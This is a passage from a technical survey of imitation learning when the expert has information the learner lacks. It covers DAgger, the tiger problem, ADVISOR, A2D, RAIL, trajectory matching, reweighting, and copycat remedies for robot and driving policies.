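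They call an expert smooth if it acts similarly in similar states. To get a smoother expert, they train it in a simulator with extra motor noise. Suppose a car has to pass through an opening, and any position up to 1 metre from the middle is safe. The learner's camera locates the middle to within 0.2 metres. An expert with perfect steering can aim anywhere in the safe range. It may aim for the left end of that range in one opening and the right end in an almost identical one, so its aim points for two openings that the learner cannot tell apart may differ by up to 2.4 metres. If noise can push the car 0.8 metres off its aim, the expert has to aim within 0.2 metres of the middle, and its aim points for those openings differ by at most 0.8 metres.

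Too much noise has the opposite effect. If the car can end up more than 1 metre off its aim, no aim is completely safe, and the expert's best choice may change a lot from one opening to the next. Song and colleagues make a similar argument and stress that it describes a possible mechanism and is not a general proof.

Their experiment supports it for two bodies, a humanoid and a dog. They trained five experts for each, with motor noise from 0.1 to 0.5. A learner then imitated each expert with DAgger in an environment where the noise was 0.2. The expert trained at 0.2 was the best prepared for that environment but not the best one to imitate. Some experts trained with more noise were easier to predict, and their learners earned more reward, by a large margin on the humanoid and a small one on the dog. When the learner's environment had no motor noise, the best expert to imitate was the one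 trained without noise.

The extra noise changes what the expert does, and so changes the labels. This differs from the disturbances in DART, which add recoveries to the expert's recordings. DAgger already collects labels on the learner's mistakes, so better coverage is unlikely to explain the gain.

A more direct method is to penalise the expert for actions the learner cannot copy. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train the expert by reinforcement learning on the task reward minus the divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the learner's. Computing the learner's actions directly would mean rendering camera images at every step, which would be slow, so they train a third network to predict those actions from the expert's input. They render images for only some steps, to update that network and the learner.

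Messikommer and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze in which the shortest route follows a safe path across a field of lava. Only the expert can tell the path from the lava. With an ordinary expert, both cloning and DAgger fail, because correct labels do not help a learner that cannot see where to step. With the penalty, the expert takes a longer route around the lava, which the learner copies easily. They measure the divergence on the states the expert visits, so the learner can still drift away from those states and may need DAgger as well.

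An expert's own score is therefore a poor basis for choosing it, as the *LEAD* experiment also suggests. The most reliable test is to train a learner from each candidate and compare the learners, but that takes a lot of computation. A less demanding first step is to use the procedure from the previous section to estimate how well histories predict each candidate's actions.

An expert can be easy to copy but bad at the task, so predictability alone is not enough reason to choose it. On the icy road, an expert that brakes gently from 50 metres every morning is perfectly predictable and always stops in time. But it takes three extra seconds on every dry approach, so whether it is the better expert depends on how often there is ice and how bad a late stop is.

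## When the learner must seek information the expert already has

A learner on the icy road could detect the ice long before the 50-metre mark by tapping the brake. The driver can see the frost, so has no reason to do this. In DAgger, the driver always gives the best action for someone who already knows the state of the road, so the labels never include tapping the brake to find out, no matter how many rounds are run.

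The labels teach the learner to use evidence it happens to get, for example if it taps the brake for some other reason, but they don't train it to tap the brake again.

### The tiger problem

The standard example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other, each arrangement equally likely. Opening the right door pays 10, opening the wrong one costs 100, and either ends the episode. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and points to the right door 85% of the time. Assume that it may listen as often as it likes. (These are payoffs, so higher is better.)

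The expert knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door at once and earns 10. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* points out that, in a similar version of the problem, the expert's demonstrations therefore never include listening. A learner that matches the expert's actions also opens a door at once, but without knowing where the tiger is, so its expected reward is (10 − 100)/2 = −45. DAgger does not change this, because the first decision looks the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, and the episode ends once a door is opened.

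A learner trained on cost-to-go does much better. The label for listening is −1 + 10 = 9, because the expert takes over afterwards and opens the right door. If the learner gives a door probability p of being the right one, opening it is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

This exceeds 9 only when p is above 109/110, or about 0.991. Each signal for a door multiplies its odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so the belief depends only on how many more signals one door has than the other.

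| Lead in signals | Belief in the leading door | Value of opening it | Value of listening if the expert then takes over | Value of listening if the learner carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 9 | 8.6 |

The learner listens until it has heard three more signals for one door than for the other. This takes 4.2 signals and earns 5.2 on average, the best any policy can do without the expert's knowledge.

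This is partly luck. The expert doesn't need the signal, so the cost-to-go label for listening would be 9 however unreliable the signal was. If the signal were right only 60% of the time, the learner would still wait for a belief of 0.991, which would take a lead of twelve and about 59 signals on average. Its expected payoff would be −50, worse than opening a door at random. Stopping at a lead of four would give about −21.

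Suppose the learner again has the 85% signal, but can also take a "wait" action that gives no reward and no information. Waiting is labeled 10, because the expert can open the right door one step later. Listening is still labeled 9, and opening a door has an expected value below 10 as long as the learner is at all unsure which door is right. So the learner waits at every step, never finds out where the tiger is, and gets no reward.

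### What this says about QMDP

Cost-to-go training leads to the QMDP policy, which chooses actions as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Listening and waiting then look equally informative, so the policy picks whichever has the lower cost. Choudhury and colleagues repeat a warning from the inventors of QMDP that such policies will not take actions to gain information. The tiger problem shows that these policies sometimes take an informative action, but only because it is also the lowest-cost way to put off a decision.

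In an example from Choudhury and colleagues, a robot has to leave a dark room, and a light switch would show it where the door is. The expert knows where the door is and never touches the switch, so the learner searches blindly. Choudhury and colleagues consider their method safe when the agent grows more certain of the hidden context whatever it does, or when the actions that reduce its uncertainty are also the rewarding ones. Their path search meets this condition, since exploring a promising point both makes progress and reveals obstacles. For problems that don't meet it, they suggest rewarding the expert during training for reducing uncertainty, but they note that the change in belief is hard to compute when the hidden context is a whole map.

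Imitating actions can also go wrong when the learner has no way to gather information. In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) remove the listening action and set the reward to 2 for choosing the left door when it is correct, 1 for choosing the right door when it is correct, and 0 for a wrong choice. A learner that matches the expert picks at random and averages 0.75, while always choosing left averages 1. Cost-to-go labels would fix this case, because they average 1 for the left door and 0.5 for the right, but they do not fix the version in which the learner can wait without penalty.

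A designer who knows which action reveals the context can script it. If every episode of the tiger problem starts with five forced listens, the expert's labels afterwards teach the learner to open the door with more signals. The learner then picks correctly 97% of the time, and its return is about 2.1 after subtracting the penalty for listening, well short of 5.2 but far better than −45. Scripting does not require the learner to train on rewards, but the other remedies need a reward signal somewhere because the expert's answers don't show how valuable it is to gather information.

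### Switching between imitation and reward

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, keep the expert as it is and change how much the learner listens to it. Their method, ADVISOR, trains the learner on a weighted sum of two losses:

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss).

The weight w is different in each situation. To set it, they train a second output of the network, the auxiliary actor, by imitation alone. It sees only what the learner sees, so it shows how well anyone with that information could copy the expert. The weight is

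w = exp(−α · d),

where d is the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary actor's, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. At the start of the tiger problem the expert is certain of a door and the auxiliary actor is at fifty-fifty, so d = ln 2. With α = 4 the weight on imitation is 1/16, and reward does most of the training. At a correct lead of three, if the auxiliary actor has learned what the signals mean, the weight is about 0.98.

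In the main test, Poisoned Doors, one door opens only with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes every episode. The expert knows which door is good and opens it. A learner without that information does best by entering the code, which the expert never does when acting from the start of an episode. With four doors, a perfect imitator would pick at random among the other three and average −0.67.

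| Training | Average reward on Poisoned Doors |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

Each figure is the expected best result from ten random choices of training settings, for the best method of its type. Reinforcement learning alone never found the code, so the expert's labels must have helped ADVISOR, presumably by supplying the next digit once the learner had begun to enter the code.

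The advantage is smaller on more ordinary tasks. When an agent had to reach given coordinates in photorealistic homes, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of episodes, against 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the agent had to find a type of object, reinforcement learning succeeded slightly more often (32% against 30%), although ADVISOR's success rate had been twice as high after a tenth of the training. This result is an exception to Weihs and colleagues' summary that ADVISOR matches or beats the other methods on every task.

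ADVISOR works with a fixed expert, such as a shortest-path program, but it needs a reward and an expert that can label the learner's own situations. It also doesn't teach the learner to seek information. With a low imitation weight, the learner is no longer trained to copy the expert and open a door, but it still has to discover listening by trial and error. This is feasible when seeking information takes one action and soon leads to reward, but much less so when it takes a long sequence of actions.

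*TGRL* (2023) sets the balance by training a second policy on reward alone and comparing its performance with that of the main policy, which learns from both the expert and the reward. It increases the expert's influence if the main policy is doing better and decreases it otherwise. This comparison directly measures whether the expert is helping, but it requires training two policies. Li and colleagues object to switching methods in general because such methods stop using the expert's knowledge exactly when the learner is struggling, which wastes an expert that may have been expensive to train.

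### Adapting the expert to the learner's view

The alternative is to change the expert until its advice suits someone who knows less. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, do this with adaptive asymmetric DAgger, or A2D. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the learner, or at first a mixture of learner and expert.
2. Update the expert by reinforcement learning, so as to raise the reward of a learner that imitates it.
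3. Train the learner to imitate the updated expert.

The second step scores actions differently from ordinary expert training. In the exact version, an action's value is its average over every situation the learner considers possible, assuming the learner takes the remaining actions in the episode. At the start of the tiger problem, opening the correct door therefore scores −45, even for an expert that knows which door is correct. Listening scores higher once the learner can make some use of the signal, so the expert starts to listen and the learner copies it.

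In practice A2D estimates these values from individual episodes, in which the right door does yield 10. Warrington and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's extra information can bias the estimates. They report that the bias is small in most environments and that tuning can reduce it.

The A2D experiments use two small grids, where each move has a reward of -2, reaching the goal has a reward of 20, and hitting a hazard has a reward of -100. In Frozen Lake, only the expert can see a patch of weak ice, so the learner should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, the learner can detour to press a button that reveals what the expert knows.

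| Task | Expert | DAgger learner | Best possible without the expert's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

A2D reached the best possible reward on both, in about as many environment steps as reinforcement learning needs when the full state is visible. Reinforcement learning from images did not find a good policy within the same budget.

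A driving simulation tested a less obvious way of seeking information. In half the trials, a child runs out from behind a parked truck. The expert knows whether there is a child and slows down only if there is. A learner that imitates the expert doesn't slow down until the child appears, which is too late. The learner should approach slowly every time so that it has time to react to what it sees. A2D learned to avoid the collisions, although it took longer to train than imitation did.

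A2D requires a reward, a simulator that exposes the full state, and a retrainable expert. The last requirement rules out people and most planning programs. Weihs and colleagues say they could not use A2D because their experts were fixed.

Li and colleagues also train the expert and learner together, in a method called Guided Policy Optimization. The expert acts in the environment and improves by reinforcement learning, the learner imitates it, and they then reset the expert to the learner's policy before the next round. They prove that, with idealised updates, the learner changes just as it would under direct reinforcement learning, with the advantage that the noisy part of the training happens in a network that sees the full state. In practice they let the expert stay slightly ahead of the learner instead of resetting it completely, because the learner gains little from imitating an expert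 that is too close to it and can't imitate one that is too far ahead. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) makes a similar compromise by keeping the expert within a fixed distance of a policy that has no privileged information.

### Restricting the expert to shared information

If the expert doesn't know where the tiger is, it has to listen too. When a designer knows which facts the learner can never recover, the simplest step is to delete them from the expert's input before training the expert. But if the expert receives a list of coordinates and the learner receives a camera image, it is often not easy to specify which information the two inputs share.

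Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, learn the overlap instead. They record what the expert and the learner each observe at the same moments, and train two encoders that turn these observations into vectors of the same kind. The training loss is low when the two vectors from one moment, z_E and z_L, are similar and vectors from different moments are not:

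−log [exp(z_Eⁱ · z_Lⁱ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z_Eⁱ · z_Lʲ / τ)],

plus the same term with the roles exchanged. Here i and j number the moments in a batch and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. A fact that only the expert observes does not help to match the pairs, so the encoders tend to drop it.

The expert then learns the task by reinforcement learning from its encoded observations. The learner uses the same policy with its own encoder, so there is no separate imitation step. Two more loss terms bring paired vectors closer and stop the encoders from changing too fast for the policy to adapt. The reinforcement learning updates must not reach the encoders, since they would put the private facts back into the encoded observations.

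The same researchers extended the tests in *RAIL* (2026). In Corners, the goal is one of four corners of a grid and only the expert knows which. In TunnelVision, the expert sees all the neighbouring cells, while the learner sees three and has to turn to see the others. In CollectHealth, the learner gathers boxes in a room using a camera, while the expert has a list of positions. In QuarterCheetah, the learner has to control a running robot using the right half of its camera images. The comparison included Messikommer and colleagues' penalised expert and COSIL, a method from *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) that adds an imitation term to the learner's reinforcement learning.

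| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Penalised expert | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, no expert | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

On the two grids, reinforcement learning without any expert did as well as RAIL, so the other methods' experts hindered them there. RAIL outperformed it only with camera images. The QuarterCheetah comparison is also not entirely even, because the baseline expert and the plain reinforcement learner became unstable at the standard learning rate and had to train at a much lower one. DAgger probably reached 84% on CollectHealth because the learner can get information there without deliberately searching for it, as moving around the room brings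 new boxes into view.

Two checks by Mammadov and colleagues support the explanation that the expert's private information caused the failures. When they gave the learners the missing information, cloning, DAgger, COSIL and the penalised expert all came close to their experts on every task. When they let the reinforcement learning updates reach the encoders, the expert still solved Corners every time, but the learner's success rate fell to 28%.

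RAIL needs paired observations, a reward and control over the expert's training, and it does not guarantee that the learner can reproduce the result. The original argument for the method also assumes that, given what both observe, the expert's private information is unrelated to the learner's. Noisy evidence can break that assumption. If the expert's input is the tiger's position and the learner's is the latest sound, the two agree 85% of the time, so the position helps the encoder match the pairs, and training encourages the encoder to keep it. Adding the learner's whole record of sounds to the expert's input should prevent this, because the position would then no longer help match the pairs. The published tests contain no noisy signals of this kind.

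### Reinforcement learning after imitation

The most common remedy is to train the learner by imitation first and then on reward. This is easy to add to an existing system and works with a fixed expert. It also addresses a familiar weakness of imitation. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) reports that DAgger learned much faster at first but then levelled off below policies trained on reward.

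When the learner needs to look for information, though, imitation can be a bad starting point for reinforcement learning. In Poisoned Doors, an imitator learns to go straight to one of the uncoded doors. Reinforcement learning then has to undo this habit and find the whole code by chance, so Weihs and colleagues conclude that starting from imitation is strictly worse than starting from scratch.

The tiger problem has the same difficulty in a milder form. Suppose the imitator still listens occasionally by accident. It has never trained on a history that contains a signal, so it then opens a door at random and averages −46. It averages −45 without listening, so reinforcement learning first teaches it to listen less. If the earlier DAgger rounds had included some scripted listening, the imitator would follow the signal and average −7.5 when it listened, and reinforcement learning would encourage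 listening from the start. Adding such episodes before the switch to reinforcement learning takes little extra work.

In their earlier paper, Mammadov and colleagues give two further reasons to avoid this route. First, it brings back the difficulties of reinforcement learning from images, which imitation was meant to avoid. Second, imitation produces a policy without the matching value estimates that many reinforcement learning methods rely on, so the policy can get worse when training resumes.

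A simulator can help with the value estimates. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains a policy whose only input is its history, while the value estimates also use the true state or extra sensors during training. Unlike the expert's cost-to-go, these estimates are based on the learner finishing the episode. In the tiger problem with a free wait, waiting is worth −45 to a learner that will open a door at random on the next step, so it no longer looks better than listening.

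### Recognising the case in advance

The earliest warning comes from the expert's behaviour. One can list the actions that would reveal the context, such as turning the camera, pressing a button or tapping the brake, and count how often the expert takes them. Slowing down and keeping a distance, as with the child behind the truck, also belong on the list but are easy to miss. If the expert never takes any of these actions, the next step is to check whether the learner gets the same information anyway during the task.

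Song and colleagues rely on a low decodability error, the learner's remaining uncertainty about the hidden state, to exclude problems that need active information-gathering. This error depends on which policy produced the histories, so the earlier simulator check on rough policies is worth repeating with policies that take the actions suspected of revealing the hidden state. If the expert's actions become predictable only with these policies, the learner will have to take information-gathering actions itself.

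During training, the mismatch between learner and expert levels off at a high value, as it did for the imitators in Warrington and colleagues' two grids. Missing context that nobody could discover has the same effect, so a high plateau alone does not show that seeking information would help. Testing a simple scripted policy that gathers information before acting can show whether it would. In the tiger problem, a policy that listened five times and then opened the door more likely to be safe beat the DAgger learner by 47 points. If a scripted policy wins like this before a large training run, the expert's labels should not be the only training signal.

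## Training when the expert cannot be asked

DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do in the situations the learner gets into. Often there is none. The driver who made the icy-road recordings may have left, or may be unable to say how hard to brake in the middle of someone else's skid. The best alternative depends mostly on whether the learner can still practise somewhere.

### Matching whole trajectories

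With a simulator, or a real environment where mistakes do little harm, one can compare the learner's episodes with the expert's and never ask what the expert would have done. Swamy and colleagues set this up as a game. One player picks the learner's policy π. The other, called the discriminator, picks a function f that scores each action after each history, and tries to find scores on which the learner and the expert differ. The payoff is

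U(π, f) = (1/T) · (E_π[Σₜ f(hₜ, aₜ)] − E_πE[Σₜ f(hₜ, aₜ)]),

where the subscripts show who acts. The learner's own runs supply the first average and the recordings supply the second. The discriminator tries to make U large and the policy player tries to make it small. If no available f pushes U above ε, and the true cost is one of the available functions, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT, even when mistakes are not recoverable.

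In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, f is a guess at the cost the expert was minimising. The method raises the guessed cost of whatever the learner does more often than the expert, retrains the learner by reinforcement learning, and repeats. It aims for the most random policy among those that match the expert's averages. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a neural network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, then rewards the learner for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's.

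The five-armed bandit shows why this prevents latching, and why f needs the history. A clone that latches onto a random arm produces the same sequences of pulls as the expert, so a discriminator given only actions could not distinguish them. But the expert's payoff averages 0.55 per pull, while a clone stuck on a wrong arm averages 0.30. The average payoff equals 0.25 plus half the frequency of the best arm, so the learner can match the expert's payoff only by pulling the best arm as often as the expert does.

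The learner must draw the right conclusions from its own failures. As in DAgger on histories, it chose every action in its training episodes, so the contexts behind each history follow p_on. It therefore learns the correct inference through reinforcement learning on those episodes, without new labels.

The learner gets much less guidance this way than from DAgger. It can tell from a score that its episodes differ from the expert's, but not which action was wrong, so training takes many more runs. Swamy and colleagues' robot experiments compared only cloning and DAgger, and their case for trajectory matching with a hidden context is theoretical.

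The choice of scoring functions also matters, particularly when the learner has to seek information. In the tiger problem, the expert never listens. A discriminator that can score listening can therefore distinguish every episode of a learner that listens first from the expert's, but only half the episodes of a learner that guesses, so guessing is the better match. If the discriminator can score only what was behind the door, listening is by far the better match. A designer who knows which outcomes matter should restrict f to those.

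### Reweighting the recordings

Spencer and colleagues use the simulator differently. Their ALICE algorithms keep the expert's recorded labels but change how much each one counts. The simplest version minimises

E[wₜ(s) · ℓ(s, π)], with s from the recordings,

where wₜ(s) is the learner-to-expert density ratio from the Goldilocks regime, taken at step t. The weighted average therefore equals the learner's error on its own states.

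The weights depend on the learner, so ALICE works in rounds, much as DAgger does. In each round, it runs the current learner in the simulator to estimate the weights, then retrains on the weighted recordings together with the losses from earlier rounds. A common way to estimate a weight is to train a classifier on equal numbers of learner and expert states. If the classifier gives a state a probability q of coming from the learner, the weight is q/(1 − q). Spencer and colleagues often raise the estimates to a power between 0 and 1, which moves extreme values closer to 1.

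Suppose a careless driver brakes late on 2% of dry approaches and the learner does so on 40%. Reweighting gives the late approaches a weight of 20 and the others about 0.6. The rule of always braking at 2.5 m/s², which was wrong on only 2% of the recorded approaches, is wrong on 40% after reweighting. Reweighting changes the result only if the learner has to trade off errors in some states against errors in others. With unlimited data, a network flexible enough to fit every recorded state would learn the same policy under any positive weights.

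The guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + Tu(ε + γ),

where ε is the weighted loss and γ is the average absolute error in the weights. The published condition leaves out the absolute value, which it needs. The true weights average 1 over the recordings, so without the absolute value, setting every weight to 1 would count as a perfect estimate and plain cloning would get the same guarantee.

ALICE assumes that the recordings include every state the learner reaches, so that no weight is infinite. It therefore cannot help if no driver ever braked late. Two variants compare the next states that the learner and the expert reach. The first needs no bound on the weights, but it assumes that some policy can return to the expert's distribution of states in one step from any situation. The second combines this comparison with the weights, and its bound does not depend on u if the weights are exact. None of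 the three showed a practical gain in Spencer and colleagues' tests, because plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert on their benchmarks.

Hidden context adds a problem that weights on histories cannot solve. Such a weight multiplies every label that follows a given history by the same number, so the mix of labels stays the same and the learner still approaches π_off. The weight has to depend on the context as well, which is possible only if someone recorded it. For a given history, the correct weight is then proportional to

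1 / Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | sᵢ, c),

because the learner's own action probabilities do not depend on c. This cancels exactly the factor that separates p_off from p_on. After one failed pull of arm 1 in the bandit, it turns the clone's belief of 0.33 in that arm into the correct 0.08. But after ten pulls of the same arm, the weights for different contexts differ by a factor of 60 million, so a handful of recordings would dominate the training.

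If the recordings include the context and a simulator is available, it is easier to clone the expert with c as an input and then use that clone as the expert in DAgger. The clone can label as many states as needed, although its labels will be poor in states that the real expert rarely visited.

### Extra recordings instead of a simulator

Sometimes there is no simulator, but there are plenty of recordings of somebody less skilled. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, use them to learn a model of how the environment responds. Their method, MILO, then plays the matching game inside that model:

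minimise over π the maximum over f of E_model[f(s, a) + b(s, a)] − E_expert[f(s, a)].

The penalty b is large wherever the extra recordings are too sparse for the model to be reliable. In practice, one can estimate b by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. The penalty keeps the learner away from situations where it could appear to do well only because the model is wrong. The extra recordings have to cover what the expert does, but not everything a learner might do.

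In a test with a simulated humanoid, the learner had 100 state-action pairs from the expert and a million samples from a policy that earned 46% of the expert's reward. MILO still imitated the expert successfully, while behavior cloning failed.

Chang and colleagues assume that the state is fully visible. Extending the idea to histories would require checking what the drivers in the extra recordings knew. If they could see the frost, a model fitted to their driving would treat a long stretch without braking as evidence of a dry road, and the learner would practise in a simulator that makes the same mistaken inference as a clone. Drivers who could not see the frost would be a better source of data for the model, even if they drove worse.

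### Making it harder to copy the last action

When the expert's recordings are all there is, most remedies change how the network uses its history. The paper in which Wen and colleagues measured copying also proposes a cure. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses the recent observations into a vector e, and another part predicts the action from e. A third network, the adversary, learns to recover the previous action from e. Training minimises

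(error in the predicted action) + λ · (information in e) − α · (adversary's error in recovering aₜ₋₁ from e and aₜ).

The last term pushes the encoder to drop information about the previous action. But a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so removing everything related to the previous action would also remove much of what the network needs to predict the current one. To prevent this, the adversary also receives the current action aₜ. Removing information that the two actions share then does not improve the encoder's objective.

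On Hopper, the full method raised the clone's reward from 16% of the expert's to 61%, close to DAgger with 1,000 queries. On Walker2d it reached 53%, well short of DAgger's 89%, and on Humanoid only 14%. Removing the previous action increased squared error on held-out Hopper data about tenfold, but the robot earned more reward, so choosing between the two networks by validation error would have meant picking the worse one. The method did not significantly improve results when the inputs were images.

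Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, change the weights on the training examples instead. They argue that cloning will favour a copying policy whenever

(error of the policy that does the task best) > (fraction of moments when the expert changes its action).

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 99 steps and starts on the hundredth. A policy that always copies the previous action is wrong 1% of the time. If the best driving policy the network can learn has an error of 3%, because images are hard to interpret, copying scores better on the recordings even though the car would never move.

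The remedy first trains a small network to predict each expert action from earlier actions alone. The network's squared error is large when the expert reacts to something new, and the remedy gives those moments more weight in training. With a weight of 5 on the moment the car starts, copying the previous action has an error of 4.8%, and the better driver has a lower error if its own mistakes are spread evenly. The extra computation took under 15 minutes even on the largest driving dataset. The method beat every alternative tested on three image-based control tasks, and it made cloning from histories work in a driving simulator.

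Giving more weight to the steps where the expert changes its action works best when the reason for the change is visible. If the traffic light is outside the camera's view, the expert appears to start driving at random, with a 1% chance at each step. Giving those starts five times the weight trains the learner to start with a 4.8% chance at each step, so it will run more red lights.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) gives the network a better shortcut than copying the previous action. A small module roughly guesses the action from the latest image alone, and the main network receives this guess and the full history. The main network could still learn to copy, but training tends to find simple functions of the inputs first, and following the guess is simpler than working out the previous action from a stack of images.

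A toy experiment in the same paper shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers trained a network on 1.5x⁵ + 2x for x between 0 and 1, where the curve is close to 1.5x⁴ + 2x. When the network also received x⁵ as an input, it followed the true curve between 1 and 2. When it received x⁴ instead, it followed 1.5x⁴ + 2x, although every training label came from the true curve. A misleading guess can therefore mislead the policy. On the icy road, the latest image at 50 metres does not show whether to brake, so the guess would not help.

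*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) separates the two inputs more strictly. The part of the network that processes the history learns to predict how the expert's action changes from one step to the next. Repeating the previous action would mean predicting no change, so the network has to learn history features that predict the changes instead.

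### Longer memories for robots

Robotics researchers returned to the problem in 2026, mostly with tasks in which a robot has to remember what it has already done. *BPP* studies four such tasks on real robots and three in simulation. As in its password experiment, it attributes failures to poor coverage of histories, and it treats the spurious correlations that networks learn as a symptom of that poor coverage.

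*BPP* therefore shrinks the space of histories. The designer describes the important events in a task, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. About once a second, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether one has just begun. The policy sees the current images and one past frame, called a key frame, for each event. If a robot misses the marshmallows twice before scooping some up, its key frames look much like those of an expert who succeeded at once. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy cannot use any key frame from the last three seconds.

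| Real-robot task | Current images only | Full history | Full history, also trained to predict past actions | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Scoop marshmallows twice | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14% | 13% | 32% | 54% |

The "70% higher" success rate in the abstract is the relative gain over the next-best method, Torne and colleagues' prediction of past actions. The absolute gain is 22 percentage points. Predicting past actions helped little on the drawer and marshmallow tasks. In the drawer task, the arm pulls back the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to grasp the key, so past actions don't show which happened.

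More demonstrations also helped eventually. On the mug task, the policy with full history got worse at first as demonstrations were added, then caught up with the key-frame policy. This fits a lack of coverage better than a mistaken belief about a hidden context, which more of the same data would not correct.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, doubt that long histories are as harmful as earlier work suggests. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the amount of data, history length and network design. With enough data and a suitable design, long histories often did no harm, and they helped a lot in tasks that needed memory. Training on 100 demonstrations with a plain history of 92 steps worked for a version of the marshmallow task, although the robot and setting differed from those in *BPP*. The network design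 that Torne and colleagues used failed badly in many of the same tests.

In two of the tasks, a robot had to move a block to the centre and later return it to its starting side. When policies with long histories managed to move the block back, they usually chose the correct side. Most of their failures came from handling the block badly, which suggests that the memory worked but the long input made the movements harder to learn.

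When data were scarce, Agarwal and colleagues got better results by varying the history length during training. One version uses the full history in 80% of training steps and a random shorter one in the rest. This raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best policy trained with a fixed long history, depending on the task. Another common technique is to train the image encoder on short histories and then freeze it. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing usually helped, while *BPP* found that it substantially hurt. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so neither result is a safe general rule.

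Some policies do the opposite and ignore their memory. *SmoLSTM* (2026) explains that reacting to the current image is the quickest way to reduce the training loss, because each step brings more than 200 new pieces of visual input. To counter this, it hides the whole observation in 15% of training steps, so the network can act only on what it has stored. It also trains the network to predict how the scene will look 5 and 10 steps later.

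Two other systems show how much working memory can help. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an average success rate of 49% on sixteen memory tasks, against 18% for the same kind of policy without memory. Compressed memory alone reached only 21%, and it worsened performance on six of the tasks. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) feeds past video directly to a pretrained model. When the researchers hid one completed pick-and-place event from the video, the model counted exactly one fewer completed event, so it was using the right evidence. On two real tasks where the decisive evidence disappears before the robot acts, it succeeded in 58% and 70% of trials.

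These gains do not remove the risk of drift. *MOON* found that full history raised navigation agents' success by 28 points while they were on the route but hurt them after they left it.

### Can recordings alone be enough?

Swamy and colleagues object to all the copycat remedies. They write that interacting with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching, and that strong guarantees for purely offline methods are therefore hard to give. Their lower bound supports a weaker claim. The cliff example shows that a policy can have a vanishing error on the expert's states and still do badly, but it does not show that every method trained on the same recordings would fail, since a clone that matched the expert exactly would never fall off the cliff.

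Ortega and colleagues have a better argument for necessity. Suppose we try to reproduce their counterfactual teaching with recordings. The learner picks an action, and the recording shows what the expert did at that point. If the expert acted differently, the recording cannot show what would have happened after the learner's action. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action does not help, however many recordings there are, because the expert may have chosen that action in a different context.

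The lorry blocking the lane illustrates this limit. Suppose both sides of the road are always open and the expert picks one at random. Alternatively, suppose one side is always closed and the expert knows which. The recordings look the same in both cases, because the car passes on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and always gets through. The learner should pick a side and go in the first case but stop in the second, where a guess would end in a crash half the time. No method can tell from these recordings which case it is in, whatever network it trains, but a few runs in a simulator would reveal the answer. Without those runs, someone has to assume what the expert knew.

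The offline methods succeed where such an assumption holds, often without stating it. In *BPP*'s tasks, the learner's history contains everything the expert needs to know. The current image doesn't show the number of scoops so far, but the history does, so a clone that fitted full histories perfectly would do as well as the expert. Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Training-free Behavior Cloning*, where the observed history has to identify the expert's next action. Their method looks up similar recorded histories and blends the actions that followed. In one task, where a robot had to move a bag to the opposite plate and remember where it had started, the method succeeded in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 8 for a trained policy without memory. They add that looking up recordings cannot resolve an ambiguity caused by missing information.

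Informative observations have the same effect when the expert does have information the learner lacks. In Wen and colleagues' robot tasks, the learner could not see the joint velocities, but these can be computed almost exactly from two successive positions. The on-policy and off-policy beliefs are then nearly the same. The remaining problem, which their remedies address, is that the network copies the previous action because doing so is easy.

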